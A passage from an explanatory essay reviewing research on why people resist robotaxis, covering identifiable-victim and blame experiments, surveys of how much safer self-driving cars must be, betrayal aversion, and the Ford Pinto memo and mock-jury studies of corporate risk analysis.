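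The second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, included a question closer to a regulator's problem. People imagined running a hospital and turning down an expensive proposal, after which a child died. In one version, the proposal was a treatment with a 0.1 percent chance of saving a child with lead poisoning. In the other, it was a screening program for a community where there was a 0.1 percent chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal dose. People felt more responsible when the child who died was the patient, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. This is the identifiable victim effect, but the result doesn't show what caused it, because the two versions differed in all four respects.

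Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the share of people saved might account for the whole effect. The share mattered again in their second study, though less. In a similar experiment, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that when a disease threatened more people, participants wanted a treatment to save many more lives before it deserved a fixed sum. This finding may not be secure either, since later researchers urge caution, citing *Numbing or sensitization?*, in which Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated two of the original studies.

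If people respond to the share of a group that is saved, much depends on how the group is described. In the earlier example, robotaxis took over 1 percent of American driving and saved 350 lives a year. That was less than 1 percent of the country's road deaths, but 90 percent of the deaths human drivers would have caused over the same miles. A company that wants people to care about the 350 should probably use the 90 percent figure.

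### Identifying someone without describing them

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether identification matters when it reveals nothing about the person. They gave students $10 each in tokens, then had them draw cards to determine which half would lose the money. Each student who kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Some of the givers drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterward.

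Students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. About the same number of people gave nothing in each group, but 46 percent of the first group gave at least half of their money, compared with 19 percent of the second. The experiment had only 76 participants, though, and the researchers assigned whole sessions to each condition, so anything peculiar to a single session could have affected the averages.

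They tested the idea again with 234 people around Pittsburgh who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, asked them in a letter to donate some of it. The charity described four families and told them either that it had already chosen which one would get the house or that it would choose later. It never revealed which family. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it hadn't, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

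If such a small change really matters, a fatal crash could affect people even before they see a photograph of the victim, just because the crash has determined who the victim is.

### Rokia and the millions

The best-known experiment gave donors much more information. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to complete a survey, then handed them an appeal from the charity Save the Children. Those who saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger, gave $2.83 on average, while those who read figures about millions of hungry people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia gave $1.17.

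Half of the participants first read a short lesson about the bias, which contrasted the money sent to Jessica McClure with the lack of reaction to children's deaths in car accidents. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the figures. The lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous to Rokia.

Two further experiments had similar results. In one, with 159 people, those who saw Rokia alone gave $2.38, while those who saw her with the figures gave $1.43, not much more than the $1.14 from those who saw only the figures. In the other, 165 people either did arithmetic or described their feelings before reading the appeal. The arithmetic group gave Rokia $1.19 and the feelings group gave her $2.34, but the two groups gave about the same in response to the figures.

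This suggests that if defenders of robotaxis lectured the public about its bias, people might care less about the person killed without caring any more about the people saved.

But the appeals also differed in how much a donation could be expected to achieve. A few dollars might change one girl's life, but no donor could expect them to make much difference to hunger in four countries. A donor could prefer to help Rokia for that reason alone, without valuing an identified life above a statistical one.

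### Larger studies and failed replications

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In the Habitat experiment, that correlation would mean a difference of about 23 cents instead of 60. The experiment would have only about a 12 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, and an 80 percent chance would require about 3,100 participants.

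The effect was more reliable in some circumstances, such as when a charity asked for money with a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for her situation. Rokia fits that description well, but most people who die in car crashes do not.

Even 0.05 may be too high, since journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalyzed the same results, found moderate evidence of this bias, and corrected the correlation to 0.002. They also repeated the research in *Sympathy and callousness* and found no effect. Identifying the victim explained between 0 and 0.3 percent of the variation in their results, compared with 6 percent in the first Rokia experiment.

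The correction is open to dispute. It uses a method Maier helped develop, which was presented in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (2023) as a way to avoid all-or-nothing decisions about publication bias. The method averages over many statistical models, including some that assume no effect. In Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a critic objected that this can pull the estimate of a real effect toward zero. But the effect looks small even without a correction. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) notes that the three most statistically powerful studies in the collection found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

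In 2005, Kogut and Ritov reported in *The "identified victim" effect* that people offered considerably more to a single sick child when they saw identifying details, including a picture, but that such details didn't increase offers to a group of eight. Majumder and colleagues also ran their own large test, in which they asked 2,003 Americans to imagine donating up to $5 toward a $500,000 drug.

| | With name, age and picture | Without |
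|---|---|---|
| One sick child | $2.75 | $2.85 |
| Eight sick children | $2.72 | $2.70 |

Participants didn't give real money, and many offered the full $5, which could have hidden some of the effect. The two failed replications also share an author, Gilad Feldman. Still, the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a different bias, since people offered less when the children were Russian than when they were American.

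Other recent tests had mixed results, but most found little evidence that identification matters. Majumder and colleagues list a set of three studies with 1,508 participants that found no overall effect of identification, and another that found no strong evidence that it makes people follow public health advice. In a third, adding a photograph did raise donations. The evidence is also divided on whether people help less when there are more victims. *Helping one or helping many?*, which combined 95 samples totalling 13,259 people, found that they do. Several later experiments did not, and in one of them three adults attracted more help than one.

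Deborah Small, who worked on both the Habitat and Rokia experiments, still said on the podcast Social Science Bites in 2023 that appeals showing a face tend to bring in more donations than appeals citing a statistic. She may be right about the best charity appeals, which professionals design to be moving, even if names and pictures have little effect on average.

### Punishing a known wrongdoer

People may also feel angrier at whoever caused a harm when that person is identified. In their 2005 paper *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein reported that people punished identified wrongdoers more than equivalent unidentified ones, even when they learned nothing meaningful about the wrongdoer. Small and Loewenstein proposed that any feeling, whether sympathy or anger, is stronger toward a particular person. In line with this, people felt angrier at the identified wrongdoers, and the anger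 helped explain the harsher punishment.

Identifying an offender made people harsher in some later studies and more lenient in others. Blanke and Twardawski planned an experiment to test whether the effect differs between victims and bystanders who punish. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews study plans before researchers collect data, accepted their plan in 2024.

People can usually find out which human driver was in a crash, just as they know which company's robotaxi was. Identification therefore sets robotaxis apart only over many crashes, when one company has to answer for its entire fleet while millions of separate drivers answer for the rest. Anger at the company could build up in a way that anger at human drivers does not. This is a guess, and the company might provoke the same anger for reasons unrelated to identification, such as the profit it makes.

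### From donations to crashes

No one seems to have published an experiment in which all participants learn how many deaths an AI system causes and prevents, but only some learn who the victims or beneficiaries are. In a simple version, researchers would give everyone the same totals for robotaxis. One group would also read about a named pedestrian whom a robotaxi killed, another about a named pedestrian whom one probably saved, and a third about neither. The researchers would then ask whether the city should allow the cars.

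Without such an experiment, anyone who attributes opposition to robotaxis to this bias is extrapolating from small gifts to people in need. Voting on what a company may do to other people is a different decision from giving away one's own money. Crashes also raise the question of blame, which hardly comes up in an appeal for Rokia. One of Jenni and Loewenstein's scenarios offers slight evidence that blame could matter more than identification. In it, the certain deaths came from contaminated yogurt and the probable ones from an allergy. Jenni and Loewenstein suspected that people gave the contamination priority partly because the distributor was easier to blame for it.

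A more basic problem with the bias explanation is that the victims of human drivers have names too. A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver leaves behind a family and photographs, just as a robotaxi's victim does. If names alone turned people against the cause of a death, people would have turned against human drivers long ago. The bias might explain why people give too little weight to those whom robotaxis save, but it can't explain why a death caused by a robotaxi makes national news when most other road deaths do not.

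The bias toward identified victims can also help supporters of the technology. Jenni and Loewenstein warned that if policy gave priority to identified victims, advocates on each side would emphasize the victims who helped their case. A robotaxi company, for example, could put on television a rider who believes the car saved her from a speeding truck, even if nobody can prove it.

A rough calculation shows how much of the opposition the effect might explain. Suppose that half of the public opposes robotaxis and that half of the public has heard about a named victim. With the average effect that Lee and Feeley found, 52.5 percent of the people who had heard would be opposed, compared with 47.5 percent of the others. With the corrected figure from Maier and colleagues, the gap would be 0.2 percentage points instead of 5. An effect as large as in the first Rokia experiment would make the gap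 roughly 40 points, enough to be a main cause of opposition, but other researchers could not reproduce that experiment's result.

Weeks of news coverage may well affect people more than a one-page letter does, so the effect could exceed 5 points. It probably matters most just after a fatal crash, when officials have to decide whether to suspend a fleet while the victim's family watches. It explains much less about why drivers' unions fear for jobs, or why Koopman and Widen object to putting pedestrians at greater risk, since neither objection depends on knowing a victim's name.

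## Why people demand more safety from machines than from human drivers

Most surveys and experiments find that people hold machines to a stricter safety standard than human drivers, though the size of the difference depends on how researchers ask. This stricter standard may explain opposition to robotaxis if victims' names and photographs explain little of it.

### How much safer people say the cars must be

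An often quoted claim is that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe as human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), the source of the figure, surveyed 499 people in China. About half answered questions about ordinary cars, and the rest about a future in which self-driving cars provide daily transport. They rated a series of death rates, from one death a year among 1,000 people to one among 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and did not name the four-to-five-times figure themselves.

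For each type of car, the researchers fitted a curve linking the death rate to the share of people who found that rate easy to accept or fully acceptable. They could then choose a level of acceptance, such as half of the respondents, read the matching death rate off each curve, and divide one rate by the other. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, used the same method with 549 people in South Korea.

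| Deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Half of respondents would accept from human drivers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Half of respondents would accept from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Actual road deaths | 188 | 85 |

Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the ratio was 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea.

Liu, Yang and Xu drew two thresholds from the Chinese results. They called the risk from self-driving cars tolerable if the cars were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, or 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths. They called it broadly acceptable only if it was about a hundredth of today's traffic risk, a level Insurance Journal (2018) compared to that of rail and commercial aviation.

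Half of the Chinese respondents would accept self-driving cars only if they were about 376 times as safe as today's roads, but half would accept human drivers only if they were about 90 times as safe as they are now. The standard for self-driving cars was therefore only about four times as strict as the standard for human drivers. A regulator who held robotaxis to the 376-fold standard would mostly be asking for a level of safety that people say they want from all traffic but have never had.

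Even the factor of four is uncertain. The death rates in the questionnaire covered a ten-thousandfold range, so a slightly greater reluctance to accept self-driving cars can produce a large ratio. Few people intuitively grasp the difference between one death in 500,000 and one in 2 million. When the Chinese respondents considered injuries instead of deaths, the ratio was only 2.4.

Liu, Wang and Vincent also checked the figure more simply, by asking South Korean students how willing they were to ride in a taxi, on a scale from 1 to 10. A taxi with a human driver scored 6.1, and a self-driving taxi with the same safety record scored 4.6. Another 120 people rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe, and it scored 5.6, close enough to the human driver's score that the difference could be chance. The researchers didn't ask anyone to rate a taxi that was two or three times as safe,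 which might have scored just as well.

### Drivers who think they are above average

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested two possible reasons why people demand more safety from machines than from human drivers. One is that most people think they drive better than average. The other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person.

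In one survey, 1,745 Americans imagined ordering a ride from Uber or Lyft. Half said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be for them to ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human driver whose safety record the company had measured. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average, the lowest safety standard in Kalra and Groves's comparison. If those people did 11 percent of American driving and switched to such cars, about 400 fewer people would die each year, out of roughly 37,000 annual deaths.

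The same people estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 percent, and those who rated themselves more highly also demanded more safety from the car. Shariff and colleagues took this as proof that people vastly overrate their own driving, but most drivers can be safer than average if a few bad ones cause most of the crashes. For example, if 20 drivers out of 100 have 80 percent of the crashes, each of the other 80 has a quarter as many crashes as the average driver.

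A second survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. No more than half can be safer than the median driver, but the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent. So people do overrate themselves, as Slotkin said. The answers about self-driving cars are harder to interpret, because the question gave examples of cars that were 10 or 50 percent safer than the average human, then asked what percentage of drivers the car would have to beat. Some people may have confused how much safer the car was than the average driver with the percentage of drivers it was safer than.

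The third study gives the best reason to doubt that overconfidence is the main cause. Half of 1,925 people recruited online first read that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as one example. On average, they rated themselves at about the 61st percentile of drivers, compared with the 73rd for those who had not read this. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not detectably less from self-driving cars. Correcting drivers' opinions of themselves may therefore do little to lower the safety people demand from robotaxis.

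Across that study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent. They already set a high standard for any stranger who might drive them. The study attributed the extra 11 points to algorithm aversion, a term that describes the gap but doesn't explain it.

Trust may partly explain why people demand more safety from machines. In the taxi experiments, people feared a self-driving taxi more, and trusted it less, than an equally safe human driver. Lower trust statistically accounted for why they accepted less risk from the self-driving taxi, but fear did not. Both helped account for why they were less willing to ride in it.

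### Safety devices that can kill

People may also dislike being harmed by something meant to protect them, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 percent chance of dying. The second had a better airbag, which cut that chance to 1 percent but added a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver.

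Most people chose a car in which 200 of every 10,000 drivers in serious crashes would die over one in which 101 would die, including one killed by the airbag. Their choice would mean 99 more deaths overall to avoid one airbag death. They understood the numbers, because they preferred the lower total when none of the deaths were caused by a safety device.

Koehler and Gershoff found the same pattern with vaccines. Participants also awarded larger punitive damages to fire victims when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had. ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds* described a later experiment in which most people again avoided the safer airbag. *Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011), which reported that research, found that more people accepted the safer product when they saw the risks presented visually or chose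 for someone else. Regulators choose for other people, so they may be less prone to this reaction than the public.

None of these experiments involved a self-driving car, and the comparison is imperfect. An airbag's only purpose is safety, but people take a taxi mainly to get somewhere, so a robotaxi is in some ways more like the refrigerator. But the more a company advertises the lives its cars will save, the more a fatal crash will seem like a betrayal. Shariff and colleagues suggested that companies talk less about safety and more about convenience, such as not having to drive to work. A pedestrian killed by a robotaxi never relied on it for protection, so betrayal explains her family's anger less well than a passenger's.

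Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, defended the people who had rejected the better airbag. They were responding to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had discussed their findings as an example of how moral rules of thumb go wrong. Betrayal aversion makes sense toward other people, because punishing a dishonest guard gives other guards a reason to be honest. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found that people were less willing to take a risk when another person's choice would decide the outcome than when chance would, even at the same odds. A company that hides a fault could likewise betray its customers. But an airbag has no intentions, and when the odds are known, accepting 99 extra deaths to avoid one caused by the airbag is hard to defend.

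### Who gets the blame for a crash

People's standards for a human or machine driver also affect how much they blame that driver after a crash. In some experiments, people blame machines more than humans, and in others they blame humans more.

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 967 judges, nearly all American. In the first experiment, 531 of them read about a taxi that hit a jaywalker who was looking at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the human driver's eyes or the self-driving taxi's sensors. The judges also read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates. On average, they assigned 52 percent of the fault to the taxi when it was self-driving, but 43 percent to the driver when a human was driving.

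In the states where these judges sat, a pedestrian who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. If a judge put 52 percent of the fault on the taxi, the pedestrian would recover 52 percent of her losses, but at 43 percent she would get no compensation. In the experiment, 67 percent of the judges would have let her recover something from the self-driving taxi, compared with 51 percent for the human driver.

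The remaining 436 judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering, because the taxi company had accepted full liability. The average award was $330,000 if the taxi drove itself and $256,000 if a person drove it, but a few very large awards raised both averages, and the median was $100,000 in both cases. The clearest difference was in the share of judges who awarded nothing, which was 13 percent for the human driver and 6 percent for the self-driving taxi.

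Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found similar results in two experiments with members of the public, reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. Participants, 198 in the first experiment and 317 in the second, read several stories about a driver's mistake, with either a human or a machine at the wheel. They blamed the machine more overall, but blame also varied with the situation. In the second experiment, it averaged about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

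Franklin and colleagues' participants thought the machine was more likely than the human to make the mistake, which is evidence against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. The participants may still have thought that a machine should meet a higher standard before anyone lets it drive, even if they doubted that it did.

*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023) reports two experiments on crashes in which the driver made no mistake. The car could not stop and had to hit either an obstacle, killing the person inside, or one or more pedestrians. On a scale from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable), 360 people gave the human driver's choices an average of 3.64 and the self-driving car's identical choices 3.18. They judged both more favorably for saving more lives. In the second experiment, with 755 people,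 the averages were 3.39 and 2.86, but naming the car's driving system "Alina" raised its score to 3.11, closing nearly half the gap.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Awad, Levine and six colleagues, including Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, reports the opposite result. Participants judged cases in which a car with two drivers, one in charge and one watching for mistakes, killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first study, which had 786 participants. The gap shrank to less than 3 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read a realistic newspaper story, so the effect on a real jury might be small.

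| | Who was driving | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Rachlinski and Wistrich | A human or a machine, alone | The machine |
| Franklin and colleagues | A human or a machine, alone | The machine |
| Mayer and colleagues | A human or a machine, alone | The machine, whose choices seemed less justifiable |
| Awad and Levine | A human and a machine together, both making a mistake | The human |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because when a machine drives alone, no human in the car can share the blame. In one of Awad and Levine's studies, the machine's blame score was 76 when it drove alone, 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it, and 49 when it was supposed to supervise a human. In the last two cases, the human had also failed, as supervisor or as driver, and a driverless car has no human in either role.

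Together, the studies suggest that a company might escape some blame by keeping a human in the driver's seat, even if its software would be safer without one. Awad and Levine's team worried that juries would put too little pressure on the makers of these partly automated cars to improve them. Rachlinski and Wistrich worried that excessive liability for fully self-driving cars would delay a safer technology.

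The judges' view of fault is easier to defend than their awards. A company could have tested its sensors for glare, whereas a human driver can't replace her eyes, and the same sensor weakness might affect every car the company runs. Rachlinski and Wistrich accepted that judges might reasonably treat a failure by a team of engineers as worse than a driver's brief lapse. But damages for pain and suffering are meant to compensate the victim, whose injury was the same whoever was driving.

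A larger experiment by Cho and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, may help separate the explanations. They planned to have 6,200 South Koreans judge crashes involving cars with and without the latest equipment for preventing accidents at night. If people mainly blame companies for precautions they failed to take, whether a car had this equipment should strongly affect their judgments. The researchers finished the experiment in March 2026.

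### Fear and experience in national surveys

AAA, the motorists' association, has the longest-running American figures on fear of self-driving cars. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In AAA's early 2025 survey, about six in ten drivers were still afraid, and 13 percent said they would trust such a car, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Fear was about as common as before the Uber crash, although Waymo's cars had by then driven about 50 million miles without a human driver.

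People who are afraid to ride in autonomous cars don't necessarily oppose them. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults whose acceptance of the cars was slightly favorable on average, at 1.28 on a scale from -5 to +5. An AAA respondent might be content for other people to use robotaxis while refusing to ride in one.

Complaints about human drivers don't seem to make people much keener on machine drivers. In a 2024 Pew survey, 49 percent of Americans said people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier, and 78 percent called drivers distracted by cellphones a major local problem. Rafe and Das (2026) analyzed the survey in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* and found that people who worried more about local driving had a slightly better opinion of AI's driving ability, other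 things being equal. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their opinion of its driving, and the two effects nearly canceled out. The survey can't prove causation, but it gives little support to the idea that reminding people how badly humans drive will persuade them to accept AI drivers.

Riding in self-driving cars might do more to reduce people's fear of them. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in, and sometimes came to trust the car too much. But comparing riders with everyone else would exaggerate the effect, because people who choose to ride are probably less afraid to begin with. Researchers could measure the effect properly by offering free rides to a random half of a group of people willing to ride, and surveying everyone before and after.

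Rafe and Das cite a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed autonomous vehicles more favorably than regular drivers did. This is a little surprising, since pedestrians and cyclists are the people whose risk rises in case B. They may have been thinking mainly of how human drivers treat them.

### Whether the extra demand is reasonable

Someone who doesn't fully believe a company's figures has good reason to want a margin. Suppose a company says its car is 10 percent safer than human drivers, and a customer thinks there is a one in five chance that the car is really twice as dangerous as they are. Her expected risk, compared with human driving, is

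0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.12

The passenger should refuse the ride, even though the car is probably safer than a human driver. With the same doubts, she should accept if the company says the car is more than 25 percent safer. To justify demanding a car five times as safe as a human driver, she would have to think there was about a 44 percent chance that it was twice as dangerous. That much distrust might have been reasonable in 2018, when hardly anyone outside the companies had good data.

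The extra safety people demand should shrink as the evidence improves. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. They already meet the demand for cars four to five times as safe where injuries are concerned, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. People who still refuse to ride in them may not know the figures, may not believe them, or may never have worried about the average crash rate. A customer could also trust Waymo's record and reasonably doubt its competitors, which publish much less.

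Losing control is a good reason for some people to want more safety. A careful driver whose own risk is half the average is no safer in a self-driving car unless it is more than twice as safe as the average driver. She can also reduce her risk by slowing down in the rain or staying home when she is tired. But losing control can't explain why people demand more from a self-driving taxi than from a human taxi driver, since the passenger controls neither. A better explanation may be that passengers know a human driver has a strong reason to be careful, because the driver would get hurt in a crash too, but they can't as easily judge a company's reasons to be careful.

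A large safety margin can also protect people from unequal risk. In the invented city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 20 of them walkers. Robotaxis that were five times as safe would kill 20 people in total, so walkers as a group would be no worse off even if every victim was a walker. If only 5 of the 100 were walkers, the cars would have to be 20 times as safe to guarantee the same result. It would be simpler to require that walkers' risk not rise, which would also let the city accept the car in case A. Most of the surveys asked only about average safety or the respondent's own ride, so there is little reason to think that respondents were trying to protect walkers.

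Some of the evidence does look like bias. Mayer and colleagues' participants knew exactly who would die and that nobody could prevent it, so they had no reason to worry about the car's general safety record. They still judged the car more harshly than a person who made the same choice. They judged it less harshly when it was called Alina, although the name didn't make it safer or change who died.

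So a demand for extra safety can be sensible when the evidence is poor or the risk is unequal, but it leads to avoidable deaths when neither is true. If the city could be sure of the figures in case A, where everyone's risk falls by 40 percent, refusing the cars until they were five times as safe as human drivers would result in 40 more deaths for every year it waited. Liu, Wang and Vincent warned that a rule based on their own finding could keep the cars off the roads and prevent the driving experience needed to improve them, and they suggested looking for a compromise.

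### What stated preferences cannot show

Most of the questions about safety thresholds are about what people would accept for themselves, not what the law should allow. Someone who would only ride in a nearly perfect car may be happy to let her neighbor use one that is twice as safe as a human driver. Shariff and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to how quickly people would adopt the cars than to when regulators should permit them. If a government waited until most people were willing to ride, it would deny the cars to those who already were.

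People also don't live by the limits they give in surveys. Half of the Chinese respondents said they would not accept human driving at more than 2.1 deaths per million people a year, yet people in China keep using roads where the death rate is about 90 times that. They need to get to work, and a question about death rates leaves out what they would lose by staying home. People who now say they would never ride in a robotaxi might likewise change their minds if the cars turned out to be cheap and easy to get.

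But people who already ride in robotaxis don't represent the public either, because they chose to try the cars, mostly in a few American cities. A ride-hailing company could learn more by offering customers the same trip with or without a human driver, varying the price difference at random, and showing only some of them the safety records. The results would show how much more people will pay to avoid a machine, and whether evidence of its safety changes their minds.

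## How people judge companies and officials who weigh deaths against benefits

A company that tells people to expect some deaths may lose their trust, even if its cars save many more people than they kill. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, took that risk at a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025. TechCrunch's transportation editor asked her whether people would accept a fatal crash caused by a self-driving car if such cars had reduced road deaths. Mawakana replied, "I think that society will," according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*.

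Waymo's co-CEO said the challenge was making sure society held companies to a high enough safety standard. She wanted companies to publish their crash records, as Waymo does, and to admit that the cars would not be perfect. She said people at Waymo talk about when such a crash will happen, not whether, and plan for it. According to *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*, she added that the company doesn't think about how many incidents are "allowable". O'Kane (2025), in *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says*, reported that she couldn't say which other companies were making roads safer, "because they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets".

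The Daily Dot wrote that the Waymo co-CEO's admission struck many people as callous. In *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*, a statement from the injury law firm Witherite Law Group, founder Amy Witherite called it "deeply disturbing" that a business would present human death as acceptable for the sake of innovation. Commenters on Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* were divided. One thought Waymo would be incompetent not to plan for a death, another compared robotaxis to vaccines, and a third called her answer the "Ford Pinto gambit".

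Mawakana had predicted what society would do, but Witherite replied as if Mawakana had claimed permission to kill. Witherite argued that robotaxis should not run without human supervision until they are at least as safe as the average human driver on every kind of road. Cars that barely met this standard would kill about as many people as average drivers do, so Witherite would also accept some deaths. Her actual disagreement with Waymo was about its evidence and motives.

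### The Ford Pinto memo

Ford's Pinto, a small, cheap car sold in the 1970s, had a fuel tank that could burst and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of waiting eight years to fix the problem because a cost-benefit analysis had shown that fixing it sooner would not be profitable. The magazine's *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) printed the figures from an internal memo.

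| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

Ford wrote the memo in 1973 to argue against a proposed federal regulation. Many people still believe it shows Ford working out that paying off victims would cost less than fixing the Pinto, but its figures covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes, in vehicles from every manufacturer. They compared the industry's costs with the benefits to society and left out what Ford might have to pay in court.

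Ford's conduct looks bad even without the memo. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer and are added to compensation. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million.

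Judge Tamura (1981) upheld the result on appeal in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*. In his account, Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank failed at about 20 miles an hour, and senior managers knew this when they approved the car. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a crash like the one that killed Gray. A former Ford executive testified that managers had put off the repairs to save money.

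The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, thought Ford was right to compare costs with benefits but that its value for a life, $200,000, was far too low. That figure mostly reflected lost earnings. Economists now usually base the value on how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $910 a year for an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death, the value American transport regulators were using when Viscusi wrote.

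In Ford's table, the benefits of the $11 change would have equaled its costs if Ford had valued each death at about $690,000. Viscusi cites an estimate of $7 million in 2000 prices, or roughly $1.8 million in 1973 prices, which would have made the change clearly worthwhile. But economists had barely begun to produce such estimates when Ford wrote its memo.

### Mock juries and companies that analyze risk

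In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether juries would punish a company for this kind of analysis even if it was done well. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a case in which a carmaker decided against changing an electrical system. The change would have prevented ten expected deaths and cost $40 million, or $400 a car. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and participants said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi tried two more versions on another 206 people and reported them in *Punitive Damages*.

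| What the company had done | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as federal regulators then did | No fewer | $10 million |
| An analysis that it ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

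The company that followed the regulators' method got the largest penalty. If the families of all ten victims sued and each received the median award plus $800,000, a company that had done no analysis would pay $18 million, and one that had used the regulators' figure would pay $108 million. A company that expected juries to award these amounts could save $90 million by not estimating the deaths.

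Viscusi suggested the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number jurors felt they had to exceed if they wanted the company to take safety more seriously. He also thought jurors compare a known victim with the small repair cost per car and forget about all the cars that never crash, which he called hindsight bias. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun replied that all the participants had read about the same accident, so hindsight could not easily explain why they punished some companies more than others. He thought the results might instead reflect a clash between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame.

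The wording of the cases partly supports MacCoun. The company that did no analysis "did not believe" the risk would be significant, whereas a company that had valued the expected deaths must have known about them. Punitive damages are for conscious wrongdoing, so a juror could reasonably punish the company that did the analysis more. But a difference in knowledge doesn't explain why the award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million when an equally informed company put a higher value on life.

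It is unclear from real verdicts whether juries punish companies for good analysis, because the analyses they have punished were mostly bad. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were badly burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, though a judge later cut the sum to about $1.1 billion. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer had valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. One juror said afterward, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." Viscusi calculated that with a proper value for each life, moving the tank would have been worth about $77 per car, so a better analysis would have favored the safer design.

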